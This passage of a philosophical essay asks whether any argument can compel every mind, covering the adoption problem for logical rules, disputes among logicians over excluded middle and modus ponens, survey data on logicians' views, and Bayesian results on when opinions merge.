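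Everyone therefore has to give up at least one thesis. Suki Finn gives up Logical Choice, and holds that people can adopt every logical principle except modus ponens and universal instantiation. The other replies try to show that Harry has more resources than the problem allows.

Cohnitz and Nicolai, whom Fairbank and Hlobil count among those who reject Fundamentality, think that any speaker of a language has most of what Harry needs. Someone who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam", because they treat the sentence as a pattern with slots to fill. Suppose this person can also use modus ponens, and we tell them that if a description fits some object, then there is something it fits. They fill in the slots to get "if this paper is white, then something is white", see that the paper is white, and conclude that something is. They have learned a new rule just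 by being told it. Intuitionists, who reject the step from "it is not the case that not-P" to "P", could start making it in the same way.

This makes the adoption problem much smaller, since most proposals to change logic don't change the skills in the recipe. But Cohnitz and Nicolai concede that people can't adopt the most basic reasoning skills, and that a blank-slate mind couldn't adopt unrestricted modus ponens. Whether filling in patterns is part of logic or only part of speaking a language, a mind must be able to do it before anyone can teach it a rule by this method.

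In *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024), Boghossian and Wright challenge Inference Dependence. Someone who resolves to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives can do so without inferring each time that the resolution covers the latest message. Some rule-following must work like this. If following a rule always took an inference, and every inference involved following a rule, nobody could make one inference without making infinitely many.

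Even if the principle could guide Harry without serving as a premise, Boghossian and Wright find another obstacle in the word "all". Suppose Harry can look at a tray and judge that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but never draws conclusions about single biscuits from such statements. The principle we offer him is about *all* universal statements, and he will read "all" in his own limited sense, so he won't draw conclusions from it about any single statement. If his understanding of "all" does commit him to drawing instances, he adopts no new rule and only notices an old commitment, like someone who realizes for the first time that anything downstream of a point downstream of a bridge is also downstream of the bridge. The same goes for any logical word whose rule we can't state without using that word or an equivalent. Boghossian and Wright therefore conclude that Logical Choice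 is false even without Inference Dependence.

Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, reject the demand in Rationality that accepting the principle must be enough by itself for someone to infer in accordance with it. They regard inference as a skill, like high jumping. Nobody can do the Fosbury Flop just by knowing that it involves planting a foot at about 20 degrees to the bar, because the jump also takes practice.

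Harry can't coach himself, however. If he follows the bare instruction "infer an instance from a general statement you believe", he will draw useless conclusions at random moments. An instruction that told him when to infer would say that *if* he wants to know about some object, and believes that it is an F and that all Fs are G, he should infer that it is G. To apply that to a particular object, he would need something very like modus ponens and universal instantiation.

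A coach can solve this problem by choosing the moment for Harry. Harry believes that all the animals in a movie talk and that Alex is an animal in the movie, and he wants to know about Alex. The coach tells him to infer that Alex talks. After many such drills, Harry makes these inferences unprompted. Devitt and Roberts consider the whole process rational because Harry hired the coach because of a principle he accepted. They add that if accepting the principle had to explain the change by itself, nobody could learn any skill from a description of it.

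Whether this counts as rational adoption depends on what we take "rational" to cover. For the question of compelling arguments, it matters more that Harry already had both premises about Alex. The coach gave him no new ones, but changed what he does with them. Devitt and Roberts say that even the coach couldn't teach Harry if he didn't already understand what it is to infer one thing from another.

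### What argument needs from a mind

An argument can lead a mind to its conclusion by reasoning only if the mind is already disposed to make the inferences the argument uses, or can build them from other inferences it is disposed to make. No argument could supply all of these dispositions, because a mind with none could do nothing with the premises. To claim that an argument compels every mind in a class is therefore to assume that every mind in the class can make the inferences the argument uses.

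A mind can still acquire those ways of inferring without argument. Devitt and Roberts think that our ancestors were inferring instances from general beliefs millions of years before the Greeks began to state logical principles. Evolution and early learning gave them the habit. An old mechanical calculator adds correctly because its makers built the rules of addition into the mechanism, though it contains no statement of them. Engineers could presumably build modus ponens into an artificial mind that lacked it, just as Yudkowsky's builders put a gray man under a transistor. Kripke and Birman can accept all this. As Fairbank and Hlobil point out, people who press the adoption problem can agree that we learn to reason and that our rules change.

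Reasons can also reshape existing habits of inference. Williamson gives the example of a child who accepts every instance of "n/n = 1" and every instance of "0/n = 0". The child then applies both to 0/0 and gets 0 = 1. On reflection, the child restricts both habits, and in time is no longer tempted to apply them to 0/0. Williamson thinks our dispositions to infer respond to evidence in much this way, although we can't change them at will.

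The failure to persuade the Tortoise does not show that logic is arbitrary. The Tortoise hasn't found a triangle for which A and B are true and Z is false. It accepts A, B and C, has considered Z, and gives no reason to doubt any of them, so it is plausibly breaking a standard of good reasoning. If so, the argument is rationally compelling even though it fails to cause assent.

The adoption problem concerns how a mind comes to use a rule, not whether the rule is correct. Boghossian and Wright observe that Kripke's original problem doesn't clearly threaten Quine's claim that experience confirms the laws of logic, since a rule could succeed in science however people came to use it. *The Adoption Problem and Relativism About Logic* (Boyd 2022) also defends the idea that experience can confirm logic, and uses a similar problem to criticize a form of relativism about logic. Fiore argues that the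 problem doesn't even rule out revising our logic by accepting new principles and drawing their consequences.

Boghossian and Wright think there is a limit to revision. Suppose Harry now reasons normally, and evidence persuades him that his scientific theory will run into less trouble if he stops using modus ponens altogether. To act on this discovery, he has to use modus ponens. The case for abandoning a rule also defeats itself if the derivation that revealed the trouble relied on the rule, because if the rule is unreliable, so is the derivation.

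Joshua Schechter objected that a derivation that uses a rule can still count against that rule. If the rule is sound, the derivation shows that something is wrong with it, and if it is unsound, that is already a defect. Boghossian and Wright reply that a failed prediction depends on many assumptions, so if the rule is sound, one of the other assumptions must be wrong. I think this answers Schechter wherever there are other assumptions to blame, as there always are in science. A thinker can still restrict modus ponens, and some logicians reject it as usually stated. But users of a restricted rule must still apply it whenever its conditions hold, so some form of detachment and instantiation survives.

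Defenders of rational convergence can use this point. A reflective mind revises its beliefs in the light of general standards, so it has to apply those standards to particular beliefs and act on the result. All reflective minds therefore plausibly share some minimal form of both rules. If so, a mind that never uses modus ponens in any form is possible but not reflective, and its refusals don't count against claims about reflective minds.

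Even minds that shared these rules might not agree. Devitt and Roberts take up a point of Gilbert Harman's about people who believe that all Fs are G and that some object is an F. They may infer that the object is G, or they may be so sure it isn't that they stop believing that all Fs are G. Modus ponens leaves the same choice. It counts against accepting the premises while rejecting the conclusion, but it doesn't determine whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise. To compel assent from every reflective mind, an argument would also need premises that every such mind would keep even if that meant accepting the conclusion.

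## Disagreement among logicians

Logicians disagree about some of the most basic laws of logic, including the law of excluded middle. If any premises could win assent from every reflective mind, the laws of logic ought to be among them. Logic is also about as favourable a test of rational convergence as humans can provide, because its experts are able and well informed, spend their working lives following arguments, and in few cases have money or friendships at stake.

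### What intuitionists and dialetheists reject

Most mathematicians use classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false and none is both. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, think that mathematics is about mental constructions and that asserting a statement requires a way to prove it. They therefore don't accept "P or not-P", the law of excluded middle, as a general law. They also reject double negation elimination, the step from "it is not the case that not-P" to "P", because showing that nobody could refute P does not prove P.

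Logicians disagree about a well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The proof starts with √2 raised to the power √2. If that number is rational, it is the example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. Classical mathematicians accept this proof, but intuitionists object that it assumes the first number is either rational or irrational, and that it does not establish which pair of numbers is the example.

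Dialetheists, of whom the philosopher Graham Priest is the best known, hold that some contradictions are true. A standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it isn't true. If it isn't true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true. Most logicians conclude that something is wrong with the sentence or with our everyday idea of truth, but Priest accepts that the sentence is both true and not true.

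In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that P and not-P are both true. From P we get "P or Q", whatever Q is. From "P or Q" and not-P we get Q. So anyone who accepts one contradiction must also accept every other claim. Priest rejects the second step. If P is both true and false, "P or Q" can be true because of P alone, so the falsity of P doesn't show that Q is true. Dialetheists can still use this step where they have no reason to expect a contradiction, but they can't treat it as a law.

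### McGee's election

The philosopher Vann McGee challenged modus ponens itself. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, used the opinion polls from just before the 1980 US presidential election. The Republican Ronald Reagan was decisively ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and John Anderson, the other Republican in the race, was a distant third. Someone who knew this could reason as follows:

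1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

The first premise is beyond doubt, since only two Republicans were running. The polls strongly supported the second, which turned out to be true. But the conclusion looks wrong, because if Reagan had lost, Carter would almost certainly have won. The argument is an instance of modus ponens whose conclusion is itself a conditional. McGee concluded that the rule is "not strictly valid", since people can have good grounds for its premises without being justified in accepting its conclusion.

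The gap can be large. Suppose Reagan has a 70% chance of winning, Carter 29% and Anderson 1%. The first premise is certain, and the second has a probability of 71%. But if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson's chance is 1% out of the remaining 30%, or about 3%.

With a simple conditional, the conclusion's probability can't fall this far. The probability of Q is always at least the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P. If we were certain that taxes would fall if a Republican won, the probability that taxes fall would have to be at least 71%, the probability of a Republican win. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) explains that this protection is much weaker when the conclusion is itself a conditional. In cases like McGee's, modus ponens fails exactly when it is also a mistake to infer "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" from "Reagan or Anderson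 will win". That inference fails here because nearly all our confidence that one of the two will win comes from Reagan's lead.

On this account, modus ponens still takes us from certain premises to certain conclusions. If Carter has no chance of winning, any probability that doesn't go to Reagan goes to Anderson, so the conclusion is certain too. We can keep modus ponens in this form, but doing so concedes McGee's point about people who, like readers of opinion polls, are only fairly sure of the premises.

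Another reply is that "if" is what logicians call the material conditional, so "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false or Q is true. McGee's premises then can't be true while his conclusion is false, and his conclusion was in fact true because Reagan won. But by the same standard, "if Reagan doesn't win, Abraham Lincoln will" was true, which suggests that the ordinary "if" works differently. Philosophers still disagree about how it works.

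Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024) argue in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens* that the argument sounds bad because of features of conversation, not because the rule fails. One is that "a Republican" can mean either a particular Republican or just some Republican or other. People who hear the second premise as a remark about Reagan will naturally find the conclusion strange. This ambiguity may well explain part of the reaction, but it doesn't remove the problem by itself, since "some Republican or other will win" also had a 71% chance in the example above.

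McGee, unlike Carroll's Tortoise, doesn't refuse to draw conclusions in general. His example needs one conditional inside another, so it doesn't challenge modus ponens in the simpler cases where people mostly use it. But an argument meant to compel every expert can't simply cite modus ponens as a law without exceptions, because at least one expert has understood that law and rejected it.

### How many philosophers accept classical logic

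The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers around the world who publish in English about their views, and 1,785 (23% of those invited) completed it. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,415 answered the question about logic. Of these, 53.6% accepted or leaned towards classical logic and 26.4% non-classical logic, while 29.5% fell under "other". The figures total more than 100% because respondents could choose both kinds of logic, as 76 did. Another 35 wrote in that they were pluralists, who think more than one logic is correct.

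Moral realism drew more support than classical logic, at 62.1%. But respondents who accept moral truths may disagree about what they are, so this doesn't mean that philosophers agree more about ethics than about logic. On a separate question, 71.4% said that true contradictions are impossible and 12.4% said that some exist. Most respondents could choose whether to answer that question, and weighting the answers by gender and specialism lowered the share for "impossible" by more than nine percentage points.

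Leaving aside "other" answers, 54.3% of specialists in logic chose classical logic, compared with 73.2% of other philosophers. We would expect the opposite if better understanding of logic led people towards classical logic. The difference could mean that studying logic weakens people's confidence in classical logic, or that people who already doubt it are more likely to become logicians.

Philosophers' views on logic did not converge between surveys in 2009 and 2020. In comparable departments, the share who chose only classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, while the share who chose only non-classical logic rose from 15.4% to 17.0%. Most of the lost support went to a mixed category that includes people who skipped the question or chose more than one answer. The 2020 form made it easier to choose several answers, which may explain part of the change. Among people who answered both surveys,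 the share who chose only classical logic fell from 52.5% to 44.5%.

### Understanding a law and rejecting it

A defender of rational convergence could reply that people who reject a basic law of logic don't understand it. If so, their rejection wouldn't count against an argument that uses the law. Paul Boghossian has defended a view of this kind: that understanding a logical word involves accepting certain sentences or inferences that contain it.

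In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argued against the view that understanding a sentence can be enough to compel assent to it. He imagined two philosophers who reject "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he believes that there are no vixens. Stephen thinks that "vixen" is vague and that sentences containing vague words can be neither true nor false. Both men speak excellent English and publish in leading journals, so Williamson thinks it would be patronizing to explain the word "every" to them.

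Williamson made the same point about a real person, Graham Priest, in a passage that Flanagan (2012) quotes in *Analyticity and the Deviant Logician*. If we overheard Priest in a pub saying that there are true contradictions, we might at first think he had misunderstood the word "contradiction", but we would find that much harder to believe after talking to him.

Wikforss explains in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* why Williamson thinks there is no easy explanation for Peter's rejection of the sentence. Peter has not made a slip, because his theory leaves him with no disposition to accept the sentence. Williamson also denies that Peter only partly understands it, since experts can fully understand a word and still misapply it because of a mistaken theory. By contrast, *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* develops a view on which only full understanding requires assent, so Peter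 could understand the sentence incompletely and still reject it. This seems a strained description of Peter, who has written articles about the word.

According to Flanagan, Boghossian is one of several critics who think Williamson's dissenters are making a simple semantic or deductive mistake. Boghossian also complains that Williamson has no satisfactory account of what it is to understand a word. Wikforss shares that complaint but agrees with Williamson that no single sentence is a test of understanding.

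Wikforss holds that understanding depends on a person's beliefs as a whole. We count Peter as competent because we know his strange theory and see that he otherwise uses "every" normally. Someone who questioned "Every vixen is a female fox" and all related inferences without giving any reasons would not seem competent. Similarly, someone who reports drinking orangutans for breakfast probably means orange juice, unless a story about a zoo or a quack doctor explains the remark. Williamson replies that such background stories only make a speaker easier to understand. But if that were so, a speaker could reject everything we normally say with "every" and still mean what we mean by it, which is very hard to believe.

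Even if Wikforss is right, her view doesn't supply the premises that a universally compelling argument needs. It implies that every competent speaker accepts *enough* of the usual sentences, but not that there is one sentence they all accept. Peter can reject one law and Stephen another, as long as each keeps most of the rest.

Warren, in *Defending Understanding-Assent Links* (2021), argues that Williamson has not shown that there are no links between understanding and assent, and that accepting such links isn't dogmatic. He doubts that anyone could speak our language and assent to nothing, but he also thinks he can answer Williamson by defending particular links, without falling back on a speaker's beliefs as a whole. If he is right, some refusals to assent do show a failure to understand. A defender of convergence would still have to show that these links cover laws that logicians dispute,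 and it is hard to maintain that Priest doesn't know what "not" means.

Oza (2020) takes a different approach in *Logical Form and the Limits of Thought*, considering what a mind needs in order to think at all. He imagines someone who checks the weather and concludes both that it is raining and that it isn't, and then both that they need an umbrella and that they don't. If all their judgements are like this, none of them depends on evidence, explains their actions or supports any other judgement. Oza doubts that this is thinking, though he admits he has no decisive argument that it isn't.

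Oza's positive argument starts from our freedom to question almost any belief while still understanding it. To do this, we must be able to notice when some thoughts support or conflict with others, and Oza holds that having these abilities consists in following logical rules. Peter, for example, rejects a law of logic *because* it conflicts with two other things he believes, so his dissent depends on the ability to notice conflicts.

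Oza concludes that every thinker must follow some logic that contains at least modus ponens and the principle of non-contradiction. He allows that several logics meet this standard and that people sometimes think illogically, as long as they tend to find instances of the rules compelling. Priest, a dialetheist, complicates the claim about non-contradiction, since he deliberately accepts a few contradictions and is obviously thinking. Every thinker plausibly tends to treat a contradiction as a sign that something is wrong. An argument can rely on that tendency, but the tendency alone can't prove to a dialetheist that the liar sentence isn't an exception.

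### Whether rival logicians mean the same thing

The disagreement may be only apparent. W. V. O. Quine said that someone who tries to deny a law of classical logic only changes the subject. If intuitionists and dialetheists use "not" in a new sense, they aren't rejecting what classical logicians accept, and the survey records a difference in vocabulary.

Flanagan defends this reading against the charge that it insults the dissenters. He suggests that we can treat Priest's claim as a misuse of "contradiction" and still take his arguments seriously as a case for changing our concepts. Before mathematicians accepted irrational numbers, they could have said that the set of numbers is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a list. Adding the irrationals gave them a better system, but Flanagan thinks it would be odd to say that this proved the old statement false. Priest insists that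 he uses words in their standard senses, but Flanagan gives this little weight because people's theories can influence their judgements about what words mean.

Two logicians who use "not" differently can still disagree about which use we should adopt when we reason about infinity or truth. *Disagreement about logic* (2022) argues that rivals can mean different things by "if", "or" and "not" and still genuinely disagree about logic. Experts who reject a classical law and experts who reject the concepts needed to state it both decline to reason classically, so the distinction makes little difference to whether an argument could compel every reflective mind.

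*Uniqueness and Logical Disagreement (Revisited)* (Andersen 2023) sets out a formal argument, also due to Williamson, that classical logicians and intuitionists are not talking past each other. Call the classical negation not₁ and the intuitionist one not₂. Both obey two rules. The first is that anything follows from P and not-P. The second is that if assuming P leads to a contradiction, we may conclude not-P. Suppose not₁-P, and assume P. The first rule lets us derive anything, including a contradiction stated with not₂, so the second rule lets us conclude not₂-P. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the two negations are equivalent. Double negation elimination therefore holds for both or for neither, and one side must be wrong about it.

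The proof requires a single language that contains both words and in which both rules apply to every sentence. An intuitionist might refuse to add a classical "not" under those conditions. The proof also doesn't apply to Priest, who rejects the first rule. It is therefore good evidence that intuitionists and their opponents really disagree, but it is less clear whether dialetheists and their opponents do.

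### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disputes, which philosophers call deep disagreements, can't be rationally resolved because the parties disagree about framework propositions, the basic commitments that normally guide how people settle disputes. The dispute over the law of non-contradiction looks like a perfect example. People usually win arguments by showing that their opponents have contradicted themselves, but this may not work against a dialetheist, who believes that some contradictions are true.

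*Searching for Deep Disagreement in Logic* (2019) tests Fogelin's claim on the debate over dialetheism. It finds that this is a deep disagreement of one kind, but that the parties can still give each other rationally compelling reasons. This is believable because they share many standards. Both sides want a theory that handles the liar sentence without implying absurdities, and both count simplicity as an advantage. Quine warned that giving up classical logic sacrifices simplicity, so "the returns had better be good". Priest has said that dialetheism would have been useful even if wrong, because it made philosophers look for arguments for a law they had taken for granted.

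The result counts against the idea that such disputes are beyond reason, but it doesn't show that reason will end them. A logician can admit that a rival theory handles a paradox more neatly and still think that its disadvantages elsewhere are too great. Andersen (2023) concludes in *Logical Disagreement* that if disputes in logic are like deep disagreements, the right response to them depends on whether people may legitimately rank logical principles differently. If they may, two logicians could accept all of each other's reasons and still choose different logics.

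### One blackboard, two attitudes

According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any proposition, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement. If this is true, two people who have the same evidence and disagree can't both be justified, and perfect reasoners with the same evidence would agree whenever that evidence justified an attitude. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 70.2% of those who answered said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19.4% said that they can't.

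Andersen attacks the thesis with an example from logic. A classical logician and an intuitionist find a proof on a blackboard. The second-to-last line is "it is not the case that not-C", and the last is "C". Both fully understand every line, and everything above the last line is their shared evidence. The classical logician believes C, while the intuitionist, who rejects double negation elimination, suspends judgement. Andersen holds that both are justified, so the same evidence justifies two attitudes.

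A natural objection is that only one logic is correct, so the lines on the blackboard justify only one of the two attitudes, even if we don't know which. Andersen answers that this begs the question against pluralists. But a defender of uniqueness can make a similar complaint, since the example refutes the thesis only if both logicians are justified, which the defender denies. The example makes the thesis harder to believe but doesn't refute it, because the thesis concerns what the evidence supports, whether or not anyone can tell.

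Another objection is that the logicians don't really share their evidence, because the same lines support different things for people who accept different rules. Andersen points out that this saves uniqueness but makes it nearly useless, since it would then apply only among people who already share a logic. Defenders of rational convergence face the same problem. If minds must already share a logic to share evidence, the claim that shared evidence leads to agreement can't explain how minds with different logics would come to agree.

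### What a computer can settle

A classical logician and an intuitionist who disagree about whether a proof is valid can still agree about a good deal. Suppose they give the proof to a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a listed rule. The program accepts the last line under the classical rules and rejects it under the intuitionist rules. Both logicians will accept both results, because each result concerns what a set of rules permits and not whether those rules are correct. The intuitionist also accepts that "either the proof passes or it doesn't", since a finite check can settle which.

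The claim that a conclusion C follows from given premises by the rules of a logic L comes about as close as any to compelling every competent expert. For the argument to persuade a mind of C itself, that mind must also accept the premises and L, and be able to apply L's rules. The adoption problem suggests that argument alone can't always teach this ability.

The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Experts accept that result but disagree about whether the hypothesis has a definite truth value. Of the 478 philosophers who answered that question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 37.7% thought that it does and 28.7% thought that it doesn't. A program can check a proof of the hypothesis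 from some new axiom, but the check doesn't settle whether to accept the axiom.

### More time and better reasoners

Logicians have argued about intuitionism for more than a century without agreeing on whether excluded middle is a general law. So no argument on this question has yet been causally compelling for everyone, even among able people who understand the arguments. But a century is short compared with the centuries or millions of years that people have proposed for a long reflection. Philosophers may also have personal reasons to hold their ground, since defending an unusual logic can make a career and giving it up can be embarrassing. Reasoners with unlimited time and without those motives might come closer to agreement.

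Rival logics agree on many inferences, which might be evidence that ideal reasoners would accept at least those. Andersen finds it appealing to think of rival logics as independent methods that confirm one another's results, but he doubts that they are independent in the required sense. Their designers certainly weren't, since they had similar brains and often similar educations. The agreement might reflect what any good reasoner must accept, or only what humans find natural.

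Better reasoning would remove disagreements that rest on errors, but the dispute over excluded middle may not rest on one. Every step that intuitionist logic permits is also valid in classical logic, so a classical logician will never find a bad step in an intuitionist's proof. The intuitionist declines to take some further steps that classical logic allows. To persuade either side, someone would have to show whether the benefits of those steps outweigh their risks, and ideal reasoners could still weigh the two differently if they started from different assumptions. Theorems about probability give conditions under which shared evidence would remove such differences.

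## Evidence, priors and the limits of agreement

Shared evidence can bring people with very different starting assumptions to the same view, as long as none of them has ruled out in advance what the evidence points to. Probability theory gives an exact version of this claim, and that version also explains why evidence can't persuade every possible mind.

A Bayesian reasoner holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes's rule:

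P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the reasoner's new probability for H.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Suppose an urn is either 80% red or 25% red, and we put each ball back after drawing it. A red ball is 3.2 times as probable if the urn is 80% red, so each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 3.2, and each white ball multiplies them by about 0.27. Someone who begins at 1,000 to 1 against 80%, and then sees 16 red balls and 4 white ones, ends at about 600 to 1 in favour of it.

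No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. So the mind that gave zero probability to the photographs of the Earth being genuine never changes its view, however many more we show it.

### Priors that wash out and priors that don't

Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown proportion, such as the share of red balls in an urn, with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. By the updating rule in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, someone with this prior who has seen *r* red balls in *n* draws assigns a probability of (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*) to the next ball being red. The prior therefore carries the same weight as *a* + *b* extra draws.

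Suppose that 80% of the draws are red. Three reasoners would give these probabilities that the next ball is red:

| Draws so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 99) | Certain of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

A reasoner with a Beta(1, 1) prior considers every proportion of red balls equally likely, while one with a Beta(1, 99) prior expects about one red ball in a hundred. After 100 draws, the Beta(1, 99) prior still has as much weight as the data. After 10,000 draws, it has about 1% of the total weight, and the two reasoners nearly agree.

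The reasoner in the last column is certain that each draw has a 1/4 chance of being red, whatever came before. Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* describes a case where this belief would be correct. A monkey tosses ten balls into an urn, choosing red with probability 1/4 each time. If the first three balls drawn are red, the fourth still has a 1/4 chance of being red, because the color of one ball gives no information about the others.

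A reasoner who starts with this belief about our urn never changes their mind, but doesn't break Bayes's rule either. Under this belief, drawing 8,000 red balls in 10,000 draws is extremely unlikely but not impossible, so the reasoner never sees anything that contradicts it.

### Learning in opposite directions

Two reasoners can obey Bayes's rule, see the same balls and revise their forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose both see four red balls and one white. A reasoner who uses Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from the Beta(1, 1) prior, gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 that the next ball is red. Yudkowsky's essay on universal arguments in Read the Sequences contrasts this reasoner with another who also obeys Bayes's rule but answers 2/7.

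Someone who knew that the barrel started with six balls of each colour and that nobody was putting any back would be right to answer 2/7, since two red balls and five white ones would be left. Before the first draw, both reasoners gave red a probability of 1/2, but they already differed about what each ball would show about the rest.

Two people can also disagree more after learning the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, imagine two polling experts forecasting a two-party election. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert considers the first party's nominee its weaker candidate and lowers their estimate to 33%. The second considers the same nominee the strongest candidate in the race and raises their estimate to 67%.

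Neither expert has made a mistake. Psychologists have observed similar polarization in people who read the same conflicting studies of the death penalty, and some psychologists thought that no sensible way of handling evidence could produce it. The election example refutes that general claim, though the people in the experiments may still have reasoned badly.

### Minds that expect the opposite of the past

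An anti-inductive mind thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. A simple version gives red the probability that Laplace's rule gives white. After four red balls and one white are drawn from a barrel, it gives red a probability of 2/7, but not because it believes the barrel is running out of red balls. If 80% of the draws continue to be red, it will keep giving red a probability of about 20%.

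Imagine minds that think the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. We might ask them why they still use this rule when it keeps failing. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines them answering, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their own rule this is a good inference, since a long run of failures makes another failure unlikely.

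The answer is circular, but so is the usual defence of induction. In a dialogue in Skillful Reasoning's *Hume's Problem of Induction*, someone who reasons this way points out that we, too, rely on induction when we say that it will keep working because it has worked before. The underlying point is David Hume's. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, he argued in the eighteenth century that past experience can't establish that nature is uniform unless we already assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

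The anti-inductive mind's probabilities are consistent. Multiplying its forecasts for successive balls gives a probability for every possible sequence, and the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to one. These probabilities form a prior from which Bayes's rule yields the mind's forecasts.

This mind does reject an assumption most people make about urns, that the order of the balls doesn't matter. It gives red-red-white a probability of 1/8 and red-white-red a probability of 1/6. Statisticians call a sequence "exchangeable" if its probability doesn't depend on order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* suggests that this is a natural way to formalize Hume's idea that the past resembles the future. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless sequence as exchangeable must reason as if each draw came from an urn with a fixed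 but unknown proportion of red balls. For such a person, seeing a red ball never makes the next one less likely to be red. But exchangeability is an assumption about the world that consistency doesn't require, and order does matter in some sequences, such as the alternation of day and night.

### When opinions must merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two reasoners with different priors. It has three conditions:

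- **Updating:** Both reasoners have consistent probabilities, including over infinitely many alternatives, and revise them by Bayes's rule.
- **Shared evidence:** Both see the same observations, which continue forever and eventually settle every question at issue.
- **Absolute continuity:** The first reasoner gives zero probability to everything to which the second gives zero probability.

If all three hold, the first reasoner assigns probability one to their opinions merging, meaning that their probabilities for every future event will eventually be as close as we like. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, both reasoners assign probability one to this. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the two-way condition as agreeing "on what events are possible".

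An arbitrary possible mind need not meet this condition. The events include facts about the whole endless sequence, such as the long-run share of red balls. The reasoner who is certain that this share is 1/4 gives zero probability to every other share. The Beta(1, 1) reasoner spreads probability evenly over all shares from 0 to 1, so it gives zero probability to a share of exactly 1/4. Each therefore gives zero probability to something the other is certain of. The Beta(1, 1) reasoner also gives zero probability to a share of exactly one half, which the anti-inductive mind is certain of.

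Even a slight doubt about its own rule could greatly change what the anti-inductive mind believes. Suppose it gave Laplace's rule one chance in a million of being the right way to forecast the draws, then saw four red balls followed by a white one, five times over. Laplace's rule would have given those 25 draws a probability about 6.7 million times higher than the mind's own rule did, so the mind would now be about 87% confident in Laplace's rule. Only a mind that gives ordinary induction a probability of zero, or extremely close to zero, can keep rejecting it for long.

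Nielsen and Stewart point out that nobody can completely follow the advice never to rule anything out, because there are too many endless sequences for any prior to give each one a positive probability. The theorem's condition compares one prior with another, so a reasoner can't meet it alone. Two priors can meet it while giving the same event probabilities of 99% and 1%, but not one in a million and zero, so it doesn't measure how close opinions are. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as saying that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data. Being "not too opinionated" is a further requirement that rationality, in the sense of consistency, doesn't guarantee.

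The theorem also sets no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulated two reasoners, with priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differed by only about one percentage point, but they still differed by 23 points on some event involving the endless sequence of future flips.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover the urn in the table above. It concerns what the reasoners themselves expect, and a Beta prior gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 80%, as it does to any other exact share. The two Beta reasoners still come to agree about the next ball, because *a* and *b* matter less as *n* grows.

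### People who share a prior

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann studied the reverse case, in which people have the same prior but different evidence. He proved that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

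Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a card-game version of Aumann's example, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Anna learns whether the card is one of the lower two or one of the upper two, and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. They want to know the probability that the card is the 1 or the 4.

The card is the 1. Anna knows it is the 1 or the 2, so she says 1/2. Ben knows it isn't the 4, so he says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's answer in advance. But Ben can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Anna would not know whether Ben had seen the 4.

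Suppose they now announce their answers in turn. When Ben says 1/3, Anna learns that he hasn't seen the 4. If the card were the 3, she would now know it and say zero. When she says 1/2 instead, Ben learns that the card is the 1 or the 2 and also says 1/2, so they agree without having shown each other any evidence.

The proof relies on more than the shared prior and the announced probabilities. According to Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, it must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes's rule, that both update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman describes cases in which only one of these four assumptions fails and people with the same prior openly disagree.

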